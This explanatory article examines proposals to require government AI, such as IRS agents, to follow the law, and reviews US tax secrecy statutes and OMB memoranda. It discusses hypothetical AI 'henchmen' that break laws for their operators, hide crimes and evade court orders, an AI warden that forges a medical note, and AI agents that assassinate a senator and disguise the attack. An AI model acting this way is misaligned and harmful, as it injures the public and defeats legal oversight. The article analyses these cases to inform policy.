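# Legal Requirements That Government AI Follow the Law

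## What does it mean to require government AI to follow the law?

Government agencies in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, flag suspicious claims and answer questions from the public. Some now also test AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions on a computer, such as searching a database, opening the files they find, and drafting and sending a letter about them. Civil servants used to do this kind of work, and the law binds them personally. Lawyers, AI developers and legislators, chiefly in the United States and the European Union, disagree about whether the law should also impose requirements on the AI itself, and what those requirements should be.

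The United States tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is close to using AI for such work. Its inventory listed 225 uses of AI in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. It is also piloting an AI agent for suspected fraud cases. In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Jim Clifford, an IRS director, says the agent would read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and hand the file to an employee. He adds that people will still make the judgments. The agency has reason to want the help. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that its headcount has stayed mostly unchanged despite more than 4,000 hires since.

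### An unlawful order at a tax agency

Suppose the IRS runs an AI agent with access to taxpayer files. A senior official gives it the names of twelve people who have publicly criticised the government and tells it to pull their tax returns for the past five years and write up anything embarrassing. He plans to pass the result to a White House aide. None of the twelve is under examination, there is no court order, and the official has no tax question to settle.

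The basic rule against this is section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*. It makes returns and "return information" confidential and bars federal officers and employees from disclosing them unless the tax code authorises it. The definitions are broad. Return information includes a person's income, deductions and debts to the tax agency, and even the fact that the agency is examining a return, so a summary of a return is protected like the return itself. Inspection means any examination of this material, and disclosure means making it known to anyone in any manner.

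Other sections of the Internal Revenue Code set the penalties. Section 7213A fits the order to pull the returns most closely. Under it, a federal employee who wilfully inspects a return without authority faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Handing the summary to the White House aide is more serious, because section 7213 makes wilful disclosure a felony, with a fine of up to $5,000 and up to five years in prison. An employee convicted under either section also loses the job.

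If the aide then asked the IRS to audit the critics, section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code would apply. It forbids the President, the Vice President, the staff of their executive offices and the heads of cabinet departments from asking any IRS officer or employee, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The maximum penalty for making the request, or for failing to report it, is again five years in prison. Sections 7213, 7213A and 7217 are described here as they appear in the copies that the Government Publishing Office certified in February 2026.

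Section 7217 has two gaps. It leaves out the Attorney General, and IBTimes UK's *Special Privilege Revealed as IRS Halts Decades of Mandatory Presidential Tax Audits* reports that some legal and tax experts think this could let the Attorney General intervene in an audit of the President. It is also written for requests made to humans. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so if a White House aide typed a request directly into one, nobody with a duty to report the request would receive it. A prosecutor could argue that the aide had indirectly asked the staff who run the agent, but the text is unclear on this point.

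The same instruction can also be lawful. Section 6103 allows Treasury employees to see returns without a written request when their duties require it for tax administration, so a revenue agent with twelve open cases may pull twelve files. Certain committees of Congress may also obtain returns. So may the President, if he personally signs a request stating each taxpayer's name, the information and years he wants, and the specific reason. The section does not list acceptable reasons, but it requires the President to report most such requests each quarter to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The example assumes that the official has used none of these routes.

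### Three requirements that share one name

A proposal that government AI "must follow the law" can mean a duty to use the AI lawfully, a ban on certain uses, or a duty to build refusal into the system. The tax example shows how these differ.

A duty of lawful use falls on the agency and its staff. Sections 6103, 7213 and 7213A already impose one, and in principle an official is equally guilty whether he opens the files himself, sends a clerk or instructs an AI agent. The agent has no such duty because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. An agency can therefore comply fully with its duty while running an agent that would carry out any order, provided that nobody gives the agent an unlawful order.

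A ban on a use, by contrast, forbids using AI for a given purpose even where the purpose is otherwise lawful. Congress might, for instance, forbid every agency to use AI to search tax records for people who hold particular political opinions. The ban would apply even if the President had signed a valid request for the returns, though an IRS clerk could still fetch them by hand. None of the tax provisions above is such a ban, but the European Union's AI Act contains a list of prohibited practices.

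The duty to build in refusal concerns the system's design. The agency, or the company that supplies the system, would have to make sure that the agent refuses the official's order. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes this for high-stakes settings such as government. The paper uses "law-following AI" to mean a system designed to refuse actions that would break a defined set of laws, even when its operator orders them. An agency could breach this duty without anyone giving an unlawful order, by deploying an agent that would have obeyed one. If the agent refuses, the official has still done wrong by giving the order, but the agent does not open the critics' files.

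Refusal by design requires an AI agent to know more than section 6103. The official in the example and the revenue agent with twelve open cases could both say "pull the returns of these twelve people." To distinguish the two requests, the AI agent needs to know who is asking, what that person's duties are, whether a case file exists, and whether the President has signed anything. Without these facts, the AI agent will either refuse a good deal of legitimate work or accept the official's word.

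### The instruments that can carry a requirement

The legal strength of any of these requirements depends on the instrument that creates it. The table ranks the five instruments available in the United States from strongest to weakest. Where two conflict, the higher one prevails.

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who can enforce it in court |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states together, normally by two thirds of each house and three quarters of the states | People whose rights the government violates, often by seeking an injunction (a court order to stop) |
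| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or by a two-thirds vote of each house over his veto | Prosecutors, where a breach is a crime; private people, where Congress lets them sue |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it, usually after public notice and comment; Congress can override it | People whom the agency harms by breaking it, who can ask a judge to set the agency's action aside |
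| Executive guidance, such as a presidential order or a budget office memorandum | The President or the office that issued it | As a rule, nobody outside the government |
| Contract | The agency and the vendor, by agreement | The agency and the vendor; outsiders only rarely |

These terms do not all mean the same thing in Europe. A European Union "regulation", such as the AI Act, is closer to an American statute because the European Parliament and the member states' ministers adopt it, and it binds governments directly. The Union's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights rank above it.

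A statute constrains officials only if someone can enforce it. In the tax example, the criminal penalties depend on federal prosecutors, who belong to the same executive branch as the official. The critics themselves can sue under section 7431 of the U.S. Code's tax title, which allows civil suits over unlawful inspection and disclosure. That section also requires the Treasury to notify a taxpayer once prosecutors have charged someone with inspecting or disclosing the taxpayer's return, or once an agency proposes to discipline an employee for it, but both happen only after the government has caught its own employee. If a superior secretly ordered an AI agent to read a critic's file and nobody reported it, the critic might never learn of any grounds to sue. Outside groups do go to court over tax secrecy. Nina Olson, the founder of the Center for Taxpayer Rights, has sued over the sharing of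 taxpayer data with immigration authorities, IBTimes UK reports, but that practice had become public.

Guidance is quicker to write than a statute, but it is also easier to replace. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced its memorandum on agencies' use of AI without involving Congress. The executive branch also handles enforcement internally. An inspector general checked five of the IRS's AI uses against the new memorandum and found that two lacked a documented impact assessment. According to ExecutiveGov, this led to a recommendation, which the IRS accepted. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* adds that other agencies' inventories have had gaps for years. An inspector general's recommendations can lead to real improvements, but they don't give taxpayers a legal claim.

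A contract can be far more specific than a statute and can list the tasks that a model must decline, but it lasts only as long as the two parties want it to. If the agency and its vendor agreed to drop a clause against searches of this kind, section 6103 would still forbid them, but nobody outside the contract, including the twelve critics, could insist on the clause.

The ranking matters most for the duty to build AI that refuses unlawful orders, because that duty is meant to hold even when the order comes from the executive branch. A President could create this duty by memorandum, but the same President or the next could withdraw it before giving an unlawful order. Only a statute, or a constitutional rule that courts read to require refusal, would put the duty beyond the executive's power to repeal.

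### Where a model's legal limits sit

A legal duty to refuse has to take effect somewhere in the technology. The core of an AI agent is a model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Developers produce these numbers by training the model on large amounts of text, then adjust them through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes an existing model's behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning, among other things, to make a model decline criminal requests. Copies of the model keep this limit. The limit is also hard to inspect, because no single number stands for "do not open a return without authority", so a lawyer could not find the rule by reading the file.

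A system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model in ordinary language before any user's request, is easier to understand. At the tax agency it might include the sentence "Open a taxpayer's file only if the request cites an open case." Anyone who can see the prompt can check what it says, and whoever controls it can rewrite it in minutes. Its effect depends on how reliably the model has learned in training to obey such instructions.

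Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check its inputs, its outputs, or the actions an agent attempts, and block whatever fails a test. A filter at the IRS could block every request for a tax return that does not include a matching case number, without any understanding of section 6103. Ordinary database permissions similarly prevent an agent from opening files that its account is not authorized to open. But these controls need upkeep. The inspector general found that the IRS had not fully connected a large taxpayer data platform to its system for tracking privileged users, and that one account without approved access had logged in, according to FedScoop's *IRS data platform has problems with access controls, watchdog says*.

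Who controls these layers depends mostly on whose computers run the model. If the vendor hosts it, the agency sends requests over a network and never holds the weights. The vendor decides how to train the model, when to update it and which filters to run on its servers. The agency usually writes the system prompt for its deployment, although the vendor can add instructions that take precedence. The agency also controls its databases and any filters it has added. The official in the example therefore faces at least one set of limits that his agency cannot change alone.

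If the agency hosts the model, it holds the weights. It may have downloaded a model that the developer published for anyone to use, or received one under a contract. The developer's training still shapes how the model behaves when it arrives. After that, the agency can fine-tune it, write the whole system prompt and choose every filter, and the vendor normally does not see the requests. In mixed arrangements, such as when a cloud company runs a vendor's model inside a government network, the contracts determine who may change what.

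A legal duty on vendors to build refusal into their models would therefore remain effective while the vendor hosts the model. Once the agency runs its own copy, the duty would have to bind the agency too, because the agency then controls every layer where a limit could be placed.

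## Why might the laws that bind officials fail when AI does the work?

The official who wanted his critics' tax returns would break the law whether or not the agency's AI agent obeyed him, so a separate duty to build an agent that refuses needs a further reason. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the laws binding officials work through the people who carry out orders. A leader with an unlawful plan usually needs many of them. Each can go to prison or lose a job, and some will think the order wrong, so any one of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. Nobody can imprison or sue an AI agent that does the same work. Unless its developers have trained it to respect the law, it may carry out an unlawful order as readily as a lawful one.

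The duty O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose would cover government roles where lawless conduct would endanger life, liberty or the rule of law, such as surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and incarceration. They would probably exempt tasks such as designing information material for national parks. They take no firm view on private users, whom the police and civil courts can reach more easily.

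The idea predates the current interest in AI agents. O'Keefe (2022), in *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, addressed it to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the field was working on AI that does what its user wants. O'Keefe pointed out that such AI will not necessarily follow the law, since some users want to break it. Readers objected that many laws are outdated, badly drafted or meant to be enforced selectively. He replied that he meant a defined set of laws and had never argued that AI should obey every law.

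The 2025 article keeps that limit and focuses mainly on government. It also proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but no rights, so that there would be some law for them to obey. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation and looks for analogues in existing legal systems, including Spain's.

### What an official risks by breaking the law

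Two federal criminal laws apply to officials who abuse their power. Section 241 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to conspire to injure or intimidate someone for using a right under the Constitution or federal law. Section 242 makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority to wilfully deprive a person of such a right. Both carry the death penalty in the gravest cases. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful check" on the executive branch.

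Victims can also sue for money. Section 1983 of title 42 of the U.S. Code lets people sue state and local officials who violate their federal rights. No general statute does the same for federal officials. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant, but it has since severely limited such suits.

Other rules weaken the threat of a civil suit. Qualified immunity protects an official from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established the right he violated. Even when a plaintiff wins, the official rarely pays. The legal scholar Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments almost always covered the damages courts awarded against police officers. For most claims over what federal employees do at work, other than constitutional claims, the Westfall Act of 1988 makes the United States the defendant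 in the employee's place. The Supreme Court also held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a President is absolutely immune from criminal prosecution for acts within his exclusive constitutional powers.

These immunities complicate the argument. O'Keefe and colleagues describe fear of personal liability as one of the strongest restraints on human officials, but they later call civil suits against officials a weak incentive. The two claims are compatible if most of the restraint comes from criminal law. In that case, an agency that replaces a federal employee with an AI agent loses little civil deterrence, but it does lose the employee's fear of prosecution and whatever respect the employee had for the law.

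### A prison with an AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison case to show how a victim could lose the right to compensation. The prison is in a state like Alabama, whose own law makes the state almost impossible to sue. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he says something disrespectful to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer, who could ask a court for an emergency order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, and the prisoner's eyesight never recovers.

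If the warden is human, the prisoner has a good case. The Supreme Court held in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that prison staff violate the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment, when they are deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs. The ruling specifically covers intentional interference with prescribed treatment, so qualified immunity would probably not protect the warden. The prisoner can sue him under section 1983, and the state will probably pay the damages, even though the prisoner cannot sue the state itself.

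Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, and it forges the same note. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", so the prisoner cannot sue the AI warden. The state has promised to cover its employees' damages, but here no employee owes any, because the pharmacist believed the note and an honest mistake does not ordinarily violate the Eighth Amendment. The state itself is still immune. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that the prisoner has no way left to obtain redress.

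That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the example leaves out the officials who installed the AI warden. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), supervisors are not automatically liable for their subordinates' violations, so the prisoner would have to show that these officials were themselves at fault, for instance because they knew of a serious danger and ignored it. This would be hard to show after a first incident but easier after a second. The company that supplied the system might also be sued for negligence or for a defective product. These suits could succeed, though they are less certain than the one against a human warden.

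A legislature could also restore the lost claim directly by making the government pay for its AI agents' wrongs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress create a right to sue the federal government for such harm and remove the immunities that would block it. Compensation would not give the prisoner his sight back, so they also want an agent that would not forge the note. Nobody ordered the forgery in this version of the story, so the agent would have to avoid choosing unlawful methods itself as well as refuse unlawful instructions.

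### Obeying the law from fear and from acceptance

Human officials also obey laws that nobody is likely to enforce against them. O'Keefe and colleagues use two ideas from legal philosophy to explain what would replace this in an AI agent. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks a rule. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, the internal point of view. Someone with this attitude accepts a rule as a standard for guiding his own conduct and judging other people's, whether or not he thinks the rule morally right.

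Two clerks at the tax agency might respond differently to the order to open the critics' files. The first, who thinks like Holmes's bad man, opens them if nobody reviews the access records. The second leaves them closed if there is no open case, even if he could never be caught.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that behaves like the first clerk, except that it tries to avoid punishment for its operator rather than for itself. It breaks the law when this helps the operator and obeys when a violation would do the operator more harm than good. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search his car. A law-following AI would behave like the second clerk. The comparison with the clerks is only about behaviour, so it does not require an AI agent to have beliefs or a conscience.

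The threat of punishment can still influence an AI henchman, but only through the person it serves. The henchman will be careful if that person fears prosecution, but the threat has no effect if he is immune or confident that nobody will find out. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an AI henchman could make discovery less likely. It would not testify against its operator in return for a lighter sentence, its operator could erase its memory, and it might hide its crimes from the operator so that he could honestly deny knowing about them.

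Whether governments will run such agents depends on what developers build and agencies buy. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand, because whenever an agent refuses an order, its operator doesn't get something he wanted. According to them, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, already instruct their models to avoid illegal activity, but it is unclear how well the models comply. So an agency could end up with an AI henchman by asking for one, or because a developer tried to train a law-following model and failed.

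### An order to kill a political rival

The prison example involves one victim and one abusive warden. In O'Keefe and colleagues' other government example, set in 2032, a President uses AI agents to stay in power. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in several swing states, but polls suggest that she would do much better against his running mate, Representative Rivera. The military has a team of AI agents for dangerous computer operations, called "Cyber SEAL Team Six" after a Navy special forces unit. Some of the President's AI advisers can pass her orders directly to the armed forces, so that she keeps control if she cannot reach the defence secretary in a crisis.

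Palmer uses one of these advisers to order the team to assassinate Stephens in secret. The agents learn from Stephens's travel plans that his self-driving campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. To hide the origin of the attack, they route their messages through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of known foreign hackers.

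The story adapts a question from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, about a President who orders the real SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Lawyers disagree about whether the majority's ruling would protect that President from prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that their example doesn't depend on the answer, because a President who merely believes she is immune might give the order. Her immunity would not make the order lawful, and human members of the unit would have a duty to disobey it, but in the example no human receives the order.

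A leader who wants to become a dictator likewise needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and O'Keefe and colleagues regard their imperfect loyalty as a significant safeguard against tyranny. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a small group could seize power if AI systems replaced the people whose help it would otherwise need, especially if those systems were loyal to one leader.

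The assassination example requires three conditions: the AI agents can plan and carry out the attack alone, the President can reach them without a human intermediary, and the operation stays secret. The military could remove the second condition by requiring a human officer to confirm every order to use force. The chain of command would again include someone who could refuse, and the AI would not need to change. The tax example requires much less, since an agent with access to the files could do the harm in minutes.

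### How the law protects people who refuse

The law gives some officials a right to refuse unlawful orders and sometimes requires them to refuse. For civil servants, the main provision is section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the U.S. Code. It forbids managers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for refusing an order that would require the employee to violate a law, rule or regulation. Congress added the words "rule, or regulation" in 2017, after an appeals court read "law" to mean only statutes. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

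This protection does not cover the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency, where an unlawful order could do particular damage. O'Keefe and colleagues also say the exact extent of civil servants' right to refuse is unclear. An employee who disobeys an order risks it turning out to be lawful.

Soldiers face a stricter rule, because disobeying a lawful order is a crime. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which contains the rules for military trials, an order is presumed lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier on trial for a crime can plead that he was following orders, but the defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A soldier therefore has good reason to obey a doubtful order and to refuse a clearly unlawful one, such as an order to kill a senator.

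Neither set of rules applies to an AI agent. Retaliation would not harm it, so it does not need the protections that employees have, but this also means its refusal can be very easy to overcome. If the tax agency's AI agent refused to open the critics' files, the official could have someone rewrite its system prompt, switch to a different model or, if the agency had the model's weights, fine-tune it to comply.

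Leaders can also replace people who refuse, but they usually face consequences. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The departures caused a public outcry and helped start the impeachment process against Nixon. But an agency can replace one AI model with another without announcing it, and a single change can affect every copy it runs.

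Somebody still has to change the system prompt, and for now that person is usually human. A technician who knew the official wanted the change in order to break section 6103 could refuse to help and would have a good claim to protection. If the official gave no reason, the technician's position would be weaker, because rewriting a system prompt is not ordinarily illegal. A law against removing an AI's legal limits would make the order itself unlawful, whatever the official's reason, and give the technician a clearer right to refuse.

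### Would the existing safeguards be enough?

One objection to requiring government AI to follow the law is that the people who give unlawful orders remain liable for them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a legal wrong will generally be responsible for it, but they answer that immunities often protect government officials in practice. They also argue that public servants should refuse illegal orders, rather than treat breaking the law as acceptable if they are punished for it. Courts take a similar view when they prefer to stop a constitutional violation rather than award money for it afterwards.

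They also worry that an AI agent at the IRS could single out political opponents for audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision that the victims could use in court. This point is weaker than the others because it depends on how the agency sets up the system. Two officials can agree on an unlawful audit in conversation and leave no record, but an agency can configure an AI agent to record every instruction it receives and every file it opens. Those records would help the victims only if the officials involved could not delete them and someone independent could read them.

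The better answer to the objection is that using AI leaves fewer people for the threat of prosecution to deter. A plan that needs a hundred people could fail if fear of prosecution leads some of them to refuse. When AI agents do the work, the only person left to deter may be the one at the top, who is likely to be the most committed to the plan. Holding that person liable is still worthwhile, but it cannot replace the caution of everyone who would otherwise have been involved.

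Courts offer another safeguard because they can cancel agency actions. The Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to set aside actions that are arbitrary or "not in accordance with law", whether a person or a machine prepared them. O'Keefe and colleagues would also let courts set aside regulatory directives that come from AI henchmen. This remedy could work well for a fine or a refused benefit, because the person affected knows about the decision and can challenge it. It would do little about a secret search of tax files, which the people affected may never discover, and it could not reverse the killing of a senator.

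A court can also order officials to stop an unlawful practice. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an AI henchman might look for ways to continue the practice without exposing its operator to punishment for contempt of court. They assume a very capable agent whose operator secretly wants it to carry on. An official who means to obey the court can usually switch the agent off.

The most direct alternative is for governments to avoid AI agents entirely, or to keep them out of the most dangerous roles. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when this would be right, but they give three reasons to doubt this approach. AI agents could improve public services. Regulators may need trusted AI systems to supervise private ones that humans can no longer check on their own. And if foreign governments adopt the technology, the United States may feel it has to follow. They argue that law-following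 AI would let a government have these benefits at less risk.

These reasons support using AI in some government roles, but not necessarily in all of them. Faster replies to taxpayers do not justify an AI prison warden, and foreign competition matters far more to the armed forces than to a state prison. A government could use AI agents widely and still reserve coercive decisions for people. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine a similar arrangement, in which AI agents prepare court documents for human lawyers to approve. This keeps a person with legal duties in the process, but that person relies on the information the AI agent selects. In the prison example, a human pharmacist stopped the medicine because he believed the forged note.

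## What do United States federal rules require of agencies that use AI?

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, already asks civilian federal agencies to keep people involved when AI shapes serious decisions. Its main policy document is Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum covers every executive department and agency, including independent regulators. It does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, which has separate rules.

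The AI in Government Act of 2020 ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI, and each agency to publish a plan for following it. Agencies must renew these plans every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill, told OMB to set terms for AI contracts and requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses. The inventory requirement lasts five years and will expire in early 2028 unless Congress extends it.

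Neither Act requires an agency to test a particular AI system, offer an appeal against its results or switch it off if it fails. Those duties appear only in OMB's memorandum. OMB could withdraw them at any time, as long as it left some guidance in place.

### Which uses count as high-impact

The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact AI". OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include a person's civil rights or privacy, access to housing, credit, employment or government services, and health and safety. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and on strategic assets such as classified information. A system can be high-impact even if a human approves every result.

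OMB adds fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, detecting fraud against government services, screening job applicants and limiting the reach of protected speech. An official who believes a listed use falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

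The words "principal basis" leave agencies considerable discretion. If an AI system ranks files and a human then reads them, the system's status depends on how much the human relies on the ranking. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's own list includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible if a person really makes the decision, but the agency that wants to use the tool also judges whether a person does.

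Once an agency has classified a use as high-impact, it must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the results it expects in real use and plan how to reduce the risks. If it cannot see the model or its code, it can query the system or have the vendor run test data |
| Impact assessment | Record the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help build the system must review this, and a named official must sign to accept the risk |
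| Monitoring | Look for harm after deployment, including possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law, and for changes to the system |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal |
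| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and take their comments into account |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. Several of the practices contain qualifiers such as "when practicable", but the requirement to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply is firmer. No outside body certifies compliance in advance. OMB can ask for the documents, but the agency does the testing, chooses the reviewer and accepts the risk in writing.

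The rules also allow two exceptions to the practices. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it, but the agency should still apply the practices where it can and let people who deal with the system opt out when possible. For a system in full use, the chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm every year that the waiver is still justified. The agency must also publish a summary.

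### What changed from the Biden administration's rules

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued a year earlier under President Biden. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, judged that OMB's 2025 revisions largely pursued the same goals. That is accurate for oversight, since OMB kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the waivers and the duty to stop using noncompliant AI. OMB merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into the single high-impact category.

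The requirements that M-25-21 dropped from M-24-10 mainly protected the people whom the AI affects. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when rights-impacting AI had led to an adverse decision about them, to let them choose a human alternative where practicable, and to check whether a system produced unequal results for different demographic groups. M-25-21 keeps a more general duty to consider civil rights and unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, and it keeps the right to human review. But someone who never learns that AI was involved has less reason to ask for a review and less idea of what to challenge.

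### What the public can see

The inventories are the public's most regular source of information about government AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report in bulk twenty kinds of everyday use, such as drafting documents or transcribing meetings, unless the use is high-impact. Agencies must list all other uses one by one, including those still in development. The public versions were due on 28 January 2026. An agency can withhold a use if disclosure would conflict with the law, but not to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment.

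For each high-impact system in full use, the agency reports whether it has tested the system and assessed its impact, and whether a fail-safe and an appeal process exist. The inventory questions do not cover which instructions the system refuses, or whether anyone has changed its legal limits since the last report. An inventory could therefore be complete and accurate without showing whether the tax agency's AI agent would obey an unlawful order.

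Many inventories have been incomplete or inaccurate. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Fifteen of those 20 agencies had gaps or errors in their entries. In July 2025 GAO found that the number of uses at 11 selected agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. The inspector general's audit of the IRS suggests that problems remain under the newer memorandum, but the audit covered too few uses to show how common they are.

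An inventory also describes a system only in general terms, so finding out what an official did with it requires records. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that the National Archives has exempted AI use for "personal convenience" from the rules on keeping federal records. An official could not plausibly describe a search of his critics' tax returns as a personal convenience, but he might describe a later chat that way if he only asked an AI system to shorten the results. At first, nobody else would be able to contradict him.

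### A ban that the agency can waive

M-25-21 does not ban any use of AI outright, but agencies can add their own bans. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) forbids its staff from relying solely on AI output to make an arrest, carry out a search or deny a government benefit. DHS also forbids using AI for improper large-scale surveillance or tracking of individuals.

A new version of the Department of Homeland Security's AI policy took effect in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in it, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The officer must document the technical and operational reasons and consult other officials. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says, "A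 rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objects that a waiver needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no end date.

The officer cannot waive the law, federal regulations or governmentwide policy, so OMB's practices and its conditions for waiving them still apply. Bowman's objection is strongest for the department's own bans, because OMB has no matching bans that would still apply. Also in September, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a part of DHS, awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency told FedScoop that it would check any AI the contractor uses against the department's policy, but that check gives limited assurance when the department can waive the policy.

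### Rules for buying AI

OMB issued a companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, on the same day as M-25-21, and the White House (2025) announced the two together. Under the aims for contracts in M-25-21, agencies should avoid depending on a single vendor, keep rights over government data, stop vendors from training their commercial products on that data without permission, and keep testing what they buy. These terms protect the government as a customer but do not require the product to refuse unlawful requests.

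A third memorandum, M-26-04, regulates how a model behaves. OMB issued it in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The memorandum applies to large language models, which generate text, and sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means putting factual accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of a political position. According to Jakub Kraus in the legal publication Lawfare, agencies had to apply the principles to all new orders for such models and add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable". For some uses, agencies can ask vendors for details of system prompts and safety filters. The memorandum expires after two years.

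The Defense Department's contract language allows it to enforce such principles firmly. Guidance that the department issued in autumn 2026 gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to violate them, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The department treats compliance as a material term, so it has contractual grounds to act if the contractor does not correct the problem. Agencies could use similar terms to address a model that helps an official break the law, but neither of the two principles covers that.

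The rules are looser when an agency downloads a free, open-source model, which is also the kind it can most easily fine-tune. Under a footnote in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies "should" check such a model against that memorandum's two principles and against M-25-21 before using it, but they do not have to apply the 2025 *Unbiased AI Principles* memorandum's requirements.

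As of 9 July 2026, OMB's list of memoranda had no later one with AI in its title. On 29 September 2026, the President ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in most official communications. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* notes that the new term has the same statutory definition for now and that agencies need not reissue older documents.

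### Separate rules for defence and intelligence

OMB's M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, such as weapons or intelligence databases. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from its rules for high-impact AI in their other systems. The Defense Department must follow those rules for its ordinary systems, but it does not have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

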